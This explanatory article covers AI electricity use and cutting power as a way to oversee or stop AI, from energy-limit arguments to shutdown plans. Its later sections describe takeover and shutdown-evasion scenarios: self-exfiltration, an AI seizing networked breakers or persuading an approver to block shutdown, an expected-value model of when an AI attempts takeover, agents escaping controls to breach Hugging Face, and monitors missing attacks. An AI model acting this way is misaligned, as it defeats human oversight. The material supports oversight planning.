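# Energy requirements of computation and electricity supply as a control point for AI

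## Electricity and AI systems: the basics

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and every step of their computation uses electricity. Most of this computation happens in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own power equipment and cooling. The largest now draw about as much electricity as a big city. Some people find this dependence on electricity reassuring, either because they think machines use too much energy ever to rival human minds, which run on about 20 watts, or because they think people can always cut the power. Both claims rest on fairly simple facts about units, wires and machines, and the easiest of these to confuse is the difference between energy and power.

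### Energy, power and arithmetic

Power is the rate at which energy is used. Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple one metre takes about one joule. Power is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so a 10-watt bulb uses 10 joules every second and 36,000 joules in an hour. Because joules are so small, electricity companies measure energy in watt-hours. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so the bulb uses 10 watt-hours in an hour. For larger amounts, the prefixes kilo, mega, giga and tera each mean a thousand times the one before. A kettle draws around 2,000 watts while a refrigerator averages perhaps 40, yet the refrigerator uses more energy in a day because the kettle runs only for minutes.

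According to the IEA (the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics), a site drawing 100 megawatts uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. That is an average of roughly one kilowatt per household, about the same as a single top-end AI chip draws.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have decimal places. FLOP measure an amount of work, as joules measure an amount of energy, while FLOP per second is a rate, like watts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce international AI agreements, notes that a limit on computing could apply to the total number of operations (FLOP) or to the speed at which a group of chips can perform them (FLOP per second).

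A worked case shows how the units fit together. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs at best about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10,000 of these chips as a 10-megawatt site, so each chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, needs about a kilowatt. Suppose a developer wants to carry out 10²⁵ FLOP, a size that the biggest AI projects reached around 2023, and suppose the chips average 40% of their top speed. Then:

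- 10,000 chips finish in about 29 days, drawing 10 megawatts and using about 7 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 800 households use in a year.
- 1,000 chips take nearly ten months and use the same 7 gigawatt-hours, but draw only 1 megawatt.

The energy a computation uses depends on the amount of arithmetic and the efficiency of the chips. For a given amount of energy, the power depends on how long the developer is willing to let the computation run. This distinction is important for control because utilities and satellites can mainly detect power.

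### Training and serving

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips work in step for weeks or months, repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights slightly. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests or take actions.

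Serving a single request can take very little energy. In 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about a minute and a half. But there are a great many requests, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that generating video, working through long chains of reasoning or carrying out multi-step tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. Serving now accounts for more of AI's electricity use than training does.

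Training and serving also respond differently to a loss of power. A big training run usually sits in one place or a few, and its developers save their progress at intervals, so in an outage they lose the work done since the last save. Serving can continue wherever someone has chips and a copy of the weights. The weights are a computer file that takes almost no electricity to copy, and a power cut at one site doesn't affect copies elsewhere.

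### From power station to chip

Electricity reaches a chip through a chain of equipment, much of which changes the voltage. At the power station, a generator produces alternating current at around 20,000 volts, and a transformer beside it raises this to several hundred thousand to reduce the heat lost in the wires. The power a line delivers is voltage times current (*P* = *VI*), while the power it wastes as heat is the square of the current times the line's resistance (*I*²*R*). At ten times the voltage, the line needs a tenth of the current to deliver the same power, and wastes a hundredth as much.

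Transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation, a fenced yard of circuit breakers and transformers, where the transformers bring the voltage back down. A large AI site often has its own substation, and the utility's equipment ends and the customer's begins near this point. The electricity then passes through switchgear, which consists of cabinets of breakers and switches that divide the supply among the building's halls, isolate faults and select between power sources. Further transformers lower the voltage to a few hundred volts.

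The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with electronics that takes over almost instantly if the supply fails. From there it runs to the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. Power units in or beside each rack convert it to direct current, commonly at about 50 volts, and small regulators next to each chip bring it below one volt. A chip drawing 1,000 watts at that voltage takes more than a thousand amperes. (This layout is changing. The IEA reports that AI data centres are moving towards high-voltage direct current inside the building, which removes some of the conversions.)

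Practically all of this energy ends up as heat, and the pumps, chillers and fans that remove the heat also need electricity. Published figures do not always make clear whether they give IT power, which covers only the computers, or facility power, which covers the whole site. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI estimates a site's power largely by measuring its cooling equipment in satellite and aerial images.

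Backup power comes from batteries between the switchgear and the racks, and from generators, usually diesel, connected at the switchgear. When the grid fails, the batteries carry the load for the minutes until the generators take over, and the generators can run as long as they have fuel. AI sites are also beginning to use the batteries in normal operation to smooth the swings in demand that occur when thousands of chips start and pause together. The IEA describes repeated swings of more than half the servers' rated load within a second, which is too fast for any turbine to follow.

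On-site generation also usually feeds in at the switchgear, but it supplies the everyday power that would otherwise come from the grid. Gas turbines are the common choice. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because it doesn't pass through the meter that measures what the customer takes from the grid. Developers mostly want it because a grid connection can take years. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) cites Elon Musk's Colossus 2, near Memphis, as a project deploying its own power. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, though it finds that most operators would rather connect to the grid. Turbines break down and need maintenance, so a site that relies on them has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses.

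Backup power delays the effect of cutting a site's grid supply. But a site that runs entirely on its own turbines has no grid supply to cut, so anyone who wants to cut its power must reach the turbines, their fuel or the switchgear.

### How much electricity AI uses now

The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours that year, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), so data centres used about 1.5% of it. Their average draw was about 55 gigawatts, less than half of the 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that Tom's Hardware reports from the IEA's latest outlook. Operators build in headroom and fill their halls gradually, so a site's capacity, which is the most it could draw, can be a poor guide to what it draws today.

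AI's share is harder to estimate. The IEA counts "AI-focused" sites, meaning those with large numbers of specialised AI chips, and projects in its central case that their consumption will more than triple to around 465 terawatt-hours in 2030. That implies at most 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little under a third of the data-centre total. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports a newer IEA projection, in which data centres reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 and AI sites account for about three-quarters of the increase. If consumption at AI sites still triples, their share must have started nearer 40%. Both shares include ordinary computing at AI sites and exclude AI work done elsewhere. On either estimate, AI uses roughly half a percent of the world's electricity.

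The IEA found that data centres' electricity consumption rose 17% in 2025, and that consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50%. Meanwhile, the energy needed for a given AI task was falling at least tenfold each year. Consumption still rose because people found more uses for AI, including more energy-intensive ones, faster than engineers could improve its efficiency.

Much of the new capacity is in a small number of very large sites. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites, whose combined capacity reached 17 gigawatts in September 2026, up tenfold in two years. Asianet Newsable reports that they will total about 50 gigawatts when complete. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts. The largest AI site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT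 power in November 2026. With cooling included, it could draw around 1,350 megawatts. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of IT power, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

These are outsiders' estimates, and they change. A separate, undated Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which would rank it first. The trend is probably more reliable than the ranking. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

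### What makes electricity a control point

A control point is a place in a supply chain where someone can observe, limit or stop an activity. Its usefulness depends on whether people can see the resource being supplied, whether they can withhold it, and how quickly and precisely withholding it works.

Large users of electricity are easy to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, and may miss smaller ones. In the worked case above, the 10,000-chip project draws about 10 megawatts and the 1,000-chip version draws far less, although both produce the same model. Epoch AI's public survey, which concentrates on large sites, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power across 86 sites as of September 2026. The rest isn't necessarily hidden.

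AI chips, the other physical input that governments try to control, differ from electricity in how they can be withheld. Very few firms can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, using machines that only ASML builds. Anyone with a turbine and a gas supply can generate electricity, but a site needs it continuously, so a supplier can cut it off long after the site has opened. A chip maker ordinarily cannot do this, because a chip works for years after delivery without its maker's help.

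How quickly control over electricity supply affects AI systems depends on the decision. A breaker opens in a fraction of a second, although backup power may keep the computers running. Refusing a new grid connection takes effect over years.

How precisely a power cut can be targeted depends on where it is made. Opening a transmission line may cut power to a whole district. A breaker at a site's own substation affects one customer, one in the switchgear affects a data hall, and a switch at the rack affects a few dozen chips. In general, more precise cuts require more cooperation from the people who run the building. No breaker can stop one program on a chip and leave the others running.

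People who look to electricity as a way to keep AI safe have three uses in mind, which depend on different properties. The first is as a natural limit. Capable systems would need more electricity than the world can supply or afford, so AI would be held back without anyone deciding to restrict it. This depends only on how much electricity the systems need, not on any of the four properties. The second is as a basis for inspection and licensing, where authorities use the demand for power to find large AI sites and attach conditions to their grid connections. This requires visibility and the ability to refuse, but it can work slowly. The third is as an off switch, which lets people stop a running system that is doing harm. This requires all four properties at once, especially speed.

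Cutting off electricity may fail as an off switch in the same cases where energy requirements fail as a natural limit on AI. People would need the off switch only if AI had got past that limit, and one way it could do so is by needing far less energy. Such an AI would also be harder to find and cut off.

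## The argument that energy needs rule out superhuman AI

The claim that electricity sets a natural limit on AI usually starts with a comparison to the brain. On some estimates, a computer that did as much computation as a brain would need more power than a large country can generate. A physicist quantified this argument in 2015, and two neuroscientists did so in more detail in 2023.

### Krauss's 120 years

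The physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption at the time. He put the brain at about 10 watts, which makes the computer 10¹² times less efficient. He assumed that the amount of computation a machine can do per joule doubles every three years. Since 2⁴⁰ is about 10¹², computers would need 40 doublings, or 120 years, to match the brain's efficiency. Krauss thought it extremely unlikely that engineers could achieve 40 doublings without changing the way computers compute. He saw no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine, so his claim is mostly about when one could be built.

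The 120 years is how long computers would take to become as energy-efficient as brains. But someone could build and run a less efficient computer if they could get enough power for it, and the largest AI sites now draw about a gigawatt.

The rate of improvement is also open to dispute. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, a reply to Krauss by a researcher at Oxford University, gives a doubling time of 1.57 years. (Sandberg's figure comes from a study of long-run historical trends and Krauss's from the decade before he wrote, so both could be roughly right for their periods.) Starting from Krauss's 10 terawatts, the two rates give:

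| Power needed by a computer equal to one mind | Doublings from 2015 | Years at Krauss's rate | Years at Sandberg's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt (one of the largest AI sites of 2026) | 13 | 40 | 21 |
| 10 megawatts (below this, satellites may miss a site) | 20 | 60 | 31 |
| 10 watts (a brain) | 40 | 120 | 63 |

So on Krauss's own assumptions, someone could run such a computer after about 40 years. For the next 20 years or so, it would be large enough for satellites to find reliably. After that, its owner might be able to hide it.

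The starting figure of 10 terawatts is also questionable, since Krauss did not explain where it came from. Sandberg estimated that the average computer in use at the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. With the better graphics chips of the day, it would power about 10²². Both figures are higher than most estimates of how many operations per second a brain performs. Sandberg cites a collection of these estimates with a median of 10¹⁸.

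With H100 chips running at top speed, 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 400 megawatts, and 10²² would take about 10 gigawatts. This conversion is rough, because the H100 reaches that speed only with low-precision arithmetic. Still, it suggests that the power needed for Krauss's machine fell in under a decade from most of the world's supply to that of one site, or perhaps ten.

Krauss had better grounds for doubting that today's kind of chip could reach the brain's efficiency. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of such chips could improve about 200-fold, which is fewer than eight doublings. Further gains would require a different technology, though the Landauer limit leaves room for them.

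### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures, primarily because of its energy needs. They start from the electricity a supercomputer uses to simulate brain tissue, so they don't have to guess how many operations a brain performs.

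The argument's example is the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct a mouse brain in software, including its cells and some of their molecules. The project's computer drew 270 kilowatts while simulating 10 million neurons, and it took more than eight hours to simulate one second of their activity. Eight hours at that power is about 7.8 × 10⁹ joules.

Stiefel and Coggan then scale this up in proportion to the number of neurons. Simulating a mouse brain, which has about 10⁸ neurons, would take 2.7 megawatts, and simulating a human brain, which has about 10¹¹, would take 2.7 gigawatts. They assume that a real human brain uses 12 watts, and report that it is about 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient than the simulation.

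However, the 2.7-gigawatt computer would run about 30,000 times slower than a brain. To keep up, it would need something like 30,000 times as many processors. Stiefel and Coggan therefore multiply 9 × 10⁸ by 3 × 10⁴ and get 2.7 × 10¹³, which they call *f*. (They justify this by saying that a slower action takes less energy. Strictly, it takes less power for longer, but the multiplication is correct.)

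They put *f* into an equation for the power that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would need:

*E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

Here *E*(brain) is 12 watts, *G* is the number of human brains that the system has to match, and *s* is the margin by which it has to beat them. They set *s* at 3 because people often say that a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans do to great apes, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. They try two values of *G*:

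- With *G* at 8 billion, so that the system has to outdo all of humanity together, the answer is 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts. This is about 2% of the Sun's total output.
- With *G* at 1, so that it has to outdo a single person, the answer is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts.

Even the lower answer is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, which they give as 1.2 × 10¹² watts.

The calculation divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10⁸. The correct result is 2.25 × 10⁸, so *f* and both answers are four times too high. The correction hardly affects the conclusion, because the single-brain system would still need about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, 200 times US capacity.

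The assumptions make much more difference. In a preprint version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan set *G* at 8 million, reasoning that about 1% of people mainly plan and coordinate human activity and spend a tenth of their lives doing so. They assumed the simulation ran 3 × 10⁵ times slower than real time, although eight hours is only about 3 × 10⁴ seconds. For the low estimate, they assumed that a less detailed imitation of a brain could do the same work with a thousandth of the energy. Their estimates were 7.78 × 10²² and about 10¹³ watts, each roughly a hundredth of the corresponding figure in the published paper.

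In the published paper, Stiefel and Coggan still mention the thousandfold saving, but say it would only reduce the problem. Applying it to the single-brain case, with the division corrected, gives about 240 gigawatts, a fifth of US generating capacity. They also write that any reasonable assumptions would put the power requirement orders of magnitude above what a large industrialised nation uses. For the single-brain case, this is wrong even on assumptions they consider.

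### Simulating a brain and doing its work

The argument depends mostly on *f*, because its value of 10¹³ produces the enormous energy estimates. If computers were as efficient as brains, *f* would be 1, and a system three times as capable as all of humanity would need 288 gigawatts.

The quantity *f* measures the energy needed to simulate cells. Stiefel and Coggan say that the design of a superintelligence is irrelevant to its minimum energy use, just as pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work whether an ox or a car pulls it. This is true of carts because the load and the distance determine the work. But the Blue Brain figure is more like the energy a computer would use to simulate the ox's muscles fibre by fibre, and nobody could work out a car's fuel consumption from that.

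Stiefel and Coggan get from simulating cells to doing tasks by explicitly assuming that equal intelligence requires an equal amount of computation. They agree that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's structure, but they think it has to do as much computing in some other way, because a single neuron does far more than the simple units in artificial neural networks. A neuron's branches process signals locally, and changes in its proteins and gene activity affect its output. The Blue Brain simulation leaves much of this out, so they regard *f* as an underestimate. They also rule out clever programming as a shortcut because, they argue, clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable.

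Sandberg had already attacked this premise in his reply to Krauss, calling it a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task, because a task can be done at different levels of description. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour. Each step of the person's reasoning takes seconds and involves huge numbers of neurons. A computer works on the items directly and finishes in microseconds. At 20 watts, the person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour, while a 100-watt processor uses well under one joule for the same task.

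Even a machine that imitates neurons may not need to reproduce all their detail. Sandberg compares a standard model of a neuron's electrical behaviour, which takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, with a simpler one that takes 13. If the simpler model captures what matters, it saves about 99% of the computation. He expects specialised hardware to save another factor of 10 to 100.

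Sandberg thinks the brain shows only that a system can think on 20 watts. Other systems might need far more or far less power for the same tasks, and he says nobody can tell which until people understand intelligence. His reply removes the reason for treating the energy needed to simulate a brain as the minimum for superhuman AI, but it doesn't show that such an AI will need little energy.

Estimates that do start from simulating a brain also disagree widely. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) assumes, as Stiefel and Coggan do, that a human-level AI would use as much energy as a simulated brain. Its estimates range from 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts, depending on how much computers improve. Stiefel and Coggan's figures imply about 3 × 10¹⁴ watts for one brain, over 3,000 times the top of that range.

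### What AI did on the power available

By late 2026 there was direct evidence on whether difficult intellectual work needs this much energy. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring areas would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs but received no human hints, solved 49 of them. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

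The run cost $116.28, or about $2.33 per problem. Even if it all went on electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour that would buy only 23 kilowatt-hours per problem. With the division corrected, Stiefel and Coggan's figures imply that a computer matching one human brain needs about 8 × 10¹³ watts. Such a computer would use 23 kilowatt-hours in about a millionth of a second, while the expert works for hours. For this kind of work, their estimate is too high by a factor of more than ten billion.

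The price may be lower than the full cost of the computing, and it may leave out much of the energy used to train the model, but neither could account for a gap of that size. A site drawing a gigawatt for 100 days would use less than 1% of the energy the estimate implies for one expert's eight-hour day.

A specialist could solve these problems by adapting known techniques, and Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once on each set of conditions. Other tests are harder. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the theoretical conditions behind published physics results and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without outside sources, the models solved between 19% and 74% of the problems, and they still made conceptual errors when they had tools. But AI has also gone well beyond routine calculation. Chandra and colleagues cite important open problems in mathematics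 that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

### What defenders can still maintain

Stiefel and Coggan anticipated evidence of this kind. They wrote in 2023 that success in limited domains would not count as human-level intelligence, which has to include the highest human abilities, among them agency and adaptation. Defenders of their argument can point out that physics agents still fall short in these abilities. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are poor at switching to a related but easier problem when the original is too hard, and they lack physicists' taste for which questions are interesting, so people still have to set the direction.

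This is a fair objection to calling the agents superintelligent, but it gives no reason to think that electricity limits them. An argument from energy would have to show that choosing a good question takes vastly more computation than answering it. Stiefel and Coggan don't show this, and they reject the view that only living things can have agency.

Physical skill may support Stiefel and Coggan's argument better. They wrote that even building a footpath, which involves spatial planning and a variety of tools and materials, took more computational performance than any AI system had in 2023. A robot has to react in real time, and one that carries its own battery has little power to spare. However, a robot can take instructions from a data centre. Stiefel and Coggan's definition of superintelligence also includes a system that only advises people, or that controls them through manipulation and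 better planning, and such a system wouldn't need physical skill.

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes the narrower claim that human-like general intelligence, in which she includes consciousness and understanding, is not feasible on digital hardware. A digital computer treats a voltage as either 0 or 1, ignores almost everything else about its materials, and uses energy to keep those other properties from interfering. She argues that organisms could not spare that energy, so brains evolved to use as many of the physical and chemical properties of living cells as they could. A digital machine could reproduce all of this only by simulating the chemistry, which she thinks would take an infeasible amount of resources.

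Her conclusion depends on how much of that chemistry matters to thinking, which she acknowledges is an open question in neuroscience. It is also compatible with digital systems having what she calls an "alien form" of information processing that people may wish to call intelligence. Such a system could be superhuman at research or planning without resembling a human mind, and her argument does not establish a minimum amount of electricity that it would need.

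## The case for power as an off switch

Although energy needs have not kept AI from doing difficult intellectual work, AI systems still need electricity whenever they run, and people control the supply. This seems to give people a way to stop an AI system that no longer obeys them. Supporters of the idea don't think it would always work, but they argue that a physical switch could work where software controls have failed.

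### From Turing to Musk

The idea is almost as old as electronic computers. Alan Turing mentioned it in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk on BBC radio. He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing brought up the off switch only to make a point about human pride, and he did not discuss whether it would work. He was imagining one large machine, with perhaps a hundred times the capacity of the computer at Manchester, and its operators would have controlled its power supply.

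Barack Obama made the same suggestion half in jest in a 2016 magazine interview, saying that someone just had to stay "close to the power cord". The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, later excerpted the interview.

In an interview reported for Fox News by Halon (2023) in *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*, Elon Musk said it might be wise for the government to have a contingency plan for shutting off power to large AI sites. When the interviewer raised the idea of blowing them up, Musk replied that cutting the power would be enough. According to The Daily Wire's transcript, he reasoned that the most capable AI would need something like 100,000 powerful computers working together, which ruled out laptops and phones and limited the number of places where it could run. He said anyone could find those places from space by their heat, and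 that he would also cut their network connections. He had no precise threshold for acting, but gave the example of a loss of control in which the administrator passwords stopped working.

Musk was right about the scale. According to Epoch AI, the leading sites in mid-2024 had computing power equal to about 100,000 H100 chips. Musk's Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.5 million.

He was also right that the heat is visible. The cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Friedland (2025) shows an Atlanta data centre in thermal imagery from the public satellite Landsat 8, and the company SatVu has published a much sharper thermal image of a Texas bitcoin-mining site, including its cooling systems and substations. But people already knew where both sites were, so these images don't show that heat alone would reveal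 an unknown one. Thermal images may be more useful for checking whether a known site is still running after someone has tried to cut its power.

### Why a physical switch might hold

The argument has four steps:

1. Computation needs energy.
2. The most capable AI systems need so much of it that it has to arrive through large, fixed equipment.
3. No software, however clever, can remove either of these needs.
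4. So people who physically control the equipment can stop the computation, even if the software no longer obeys them.

Erasing information takes energy. The least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and today's chips use far more. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even a superintelligence would have to obey the conservation of energy. Its power would have to come from a source such as sunlight, fuel or the Earth's heat, and it would need equipment to collect that energy and carry it to where it was used.

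The second step is that AI today needs a lot of power, at sites that take a year or more to build. Epoch AI reports that a single cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, and that the sites it tracks take between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt. An AI system could copy its own weights to another building much faster than anyone could build another substation. Few countries could power many such sites. Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts would be about 5% of average American generation, but about half of France's and 90% of Britain's. If the largest systems stay in a few countries, only a few governments would need to be able to cut their power.

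In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American policy research organisation, develop the reasoning behind the third step. They propose protecting people from a superintelligence the way security engineers protect secrets, by relying on facts of physics or mathematics that no attacker can change. In their example, two people want to exchange a message that an AI is trying to intercept. As the AI's assumed abilities grow, the two people take their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals and finally encrypt the message with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. No amount of intelligence can break a properly used one-time pad, because the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length.

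An open circuit breaker is a similar safeguard. No current flows while its contacts are apart, whatever program was running on the computers it supplies. But if people can open the breaker only through a networked control system, an AI that takes over that system also controls the breaker. The argument therefore requires a breaker that someone can open by hand or through wiring that the site's computers can't reach.

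Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their view a hypothesis and don't promise a perfect defence. They expect physical safeguards to slow an attacker down and make it easier to detect. Because an AI might try to persuade the people in charge, they also suggest requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. If several people all had to agree before the power could be cut, an AI could prevent the shutdown by persuading one of them to refuse, whereas if they all had to agree before power could be restored, it would have to persuade every one of them.

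The Effective Altruism Forum essay uses chess to argue that a physical disadvantage can outweigh superior intelligence. It rates the chess program AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a grandmaster at about 2,500. A pawn is worth around 200 points, so playing without its queen should bring AlphaZero down to about 1,500, and the grandmaster should win easily. The essay extrapolates this from the value of a pawn and reports no such match. Even if the estimate is right, AlphaZero would start without its queen, whereas people would have to cut off an AI's electricity after the conflict had begun. The comparison works best if people have installed the switch and decided who can use it before they need it.

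### Gruetzemacher's framework

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes power cuts in a wider emergency plan. It addresses catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. People need a plan for responding to the costly cases, and they need to make changes in the world beforehand so that the impossible cases become merely costly.

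His plan targets what he calls survival dependencies, the infrastructure that an advanced AI system needs in order to keep operating. There are five kinds:

- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production, such as factories
- power generation and distribution

A system would need all five to function globally, but it might survive in one region with only some of them. Gruetzemacher lists them roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do to people, with power last.

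How people should respond depends on whether the loss of control is an accident or the work of a hostile system. In an accident, many AI systems might interact so quickly that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene, as in a stock market flash crash. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for this, by which he means any automatic mechanism that separates the systems and lets people reset them quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. If the mechanism fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

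A hostile system would adapt to whatever people did, so a quick reset could be dangerous. Gruetzemacher recommends responding to such a system with a ladder of increasingly severe measures, adapted from nuclear strategy. People would choose each step deliberately, with more senior officials authorising the more drastic ones, and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was over.

He also sorts the measures into three classes by severity. The last column below applies his definitions to power cuts:

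| Class | Against accidents | Against hostile systems | Power cuts of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | One site, or part of it |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks | Network shutdowns, denying access to computing | Groups of AI sites |
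| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutting down power and production | The public power system |

Cutting power to an AI site is therefore a very different measure from shutting down the grid. Musk's proposal belongs in Class 0 or Class 1, depending on how many sites it covers. Vermeer told USA Today in September 2026 that stopping AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", perhaps just a matter of pulling a plug. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown, by contrast, to harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He would reserve it for when humanity was about to lose control of its future, and he generally opposes triggering it automatically because a false alarm would do so much harm. In general, he thinks people should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens at least as much damage as the measures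 would cause.

At any scale, cutting the power only contains the system, because the weights remain in storage and the system may start again when the power returns. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to eliminate the threat before they lift the measures. For example, computers might restart in a restricted safe mode for inspection, or people might disconnect the networks before restoring power.

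To preserve these options, he proposes that people keep a fast physical way to shut down all large-scale power generation and distribution, one that no cyberattack alone could bypass. Restarting would require two people to authenticate in person, so turning the power off would be easier than turning it back on.

### Deterrence

Gruetzemacher argues that good preparations could prevent some incidents, because a hostile AI that expected people to shut it down might decide not to act. The argument doesn't apply to accidents, since nothing chooses to cause them.

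He gives no formula, but his reasoning amounts to a comparison of expected values. Suppose that an AI values a successful takeover at *W*, a failed attempt at *L*, and continuing under human control at *C*, and that an attempt would succeed with probability *p*. It does better by trying only if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

If *W* is 100, *L* is 0 and *C* is 20, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success, *p*, is above 20%. A reliable off switch lowers *p*. Gruetzemacher adds that uncertainty about how people would respond makes a takeover harder to plan.

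The threat has to be credible, and a threat to black out a country may not be, because its leaders might refuse to carry it out. This is one reason Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare food supplies, medicine and spare power capacity for an emergency. If a country could get through a long blackout, its leaders would be more willing to order one, and an AI would have more reason to believe the threat. A threat to cut power to one site is much more credible because it would be far less disruptive, but it would deter only a system that couldn't continue elsewhere.

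Deterrence also depends on what the AI would lose by waiting. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system might take significant risks if it knew its developers were about to replace it. In the example above, if imminent replacement reduced *C* from 20 to 2, an attempt would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 2%. He presents no experiments on whether AI systems respond to such threats, so deterrence is best seen as a possible extra benefit of a switch that people should want anyway.

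### The conditions

A power cut works only if people know which site to cut off. Finding large data centres is only part of the task, because outsiders often don't know who is using the computers inside, as Epoch AI notes. But the developer of a runaway system would probably know where it had been running, and could at least tell the authorities where to start.

The system also has to be concentrated there. Gruetzemacher says that Class 1 measures assume an AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and that they would have to check this assumption for a hostile system. He classifies hostile systems by their capability and by how deeply they are established in the world's infrastructure. A power cut is most promising against a highly capable system that has just escaped control and has no backup elsewhere, a period he calls the self-exfiltration window. He expects a swarm of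 much less capable systems, spread across cloud services and household devices, to be hard to eradicate. If capable AI needs less power, it can run in more places, which weakens the case for power as an off switch.

Finally, someone has to act in time, and Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. He thinks that, without major regulation, developers are probably the only ones who could stop a hostile system before the response had to go beyond a single site. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* advises developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. Bills in Congress would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

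How much warning they would get is uncertain. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an incident in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would be ample time to open a breaker. But Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, the monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time.

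## The case for power as a point of inspection and permission

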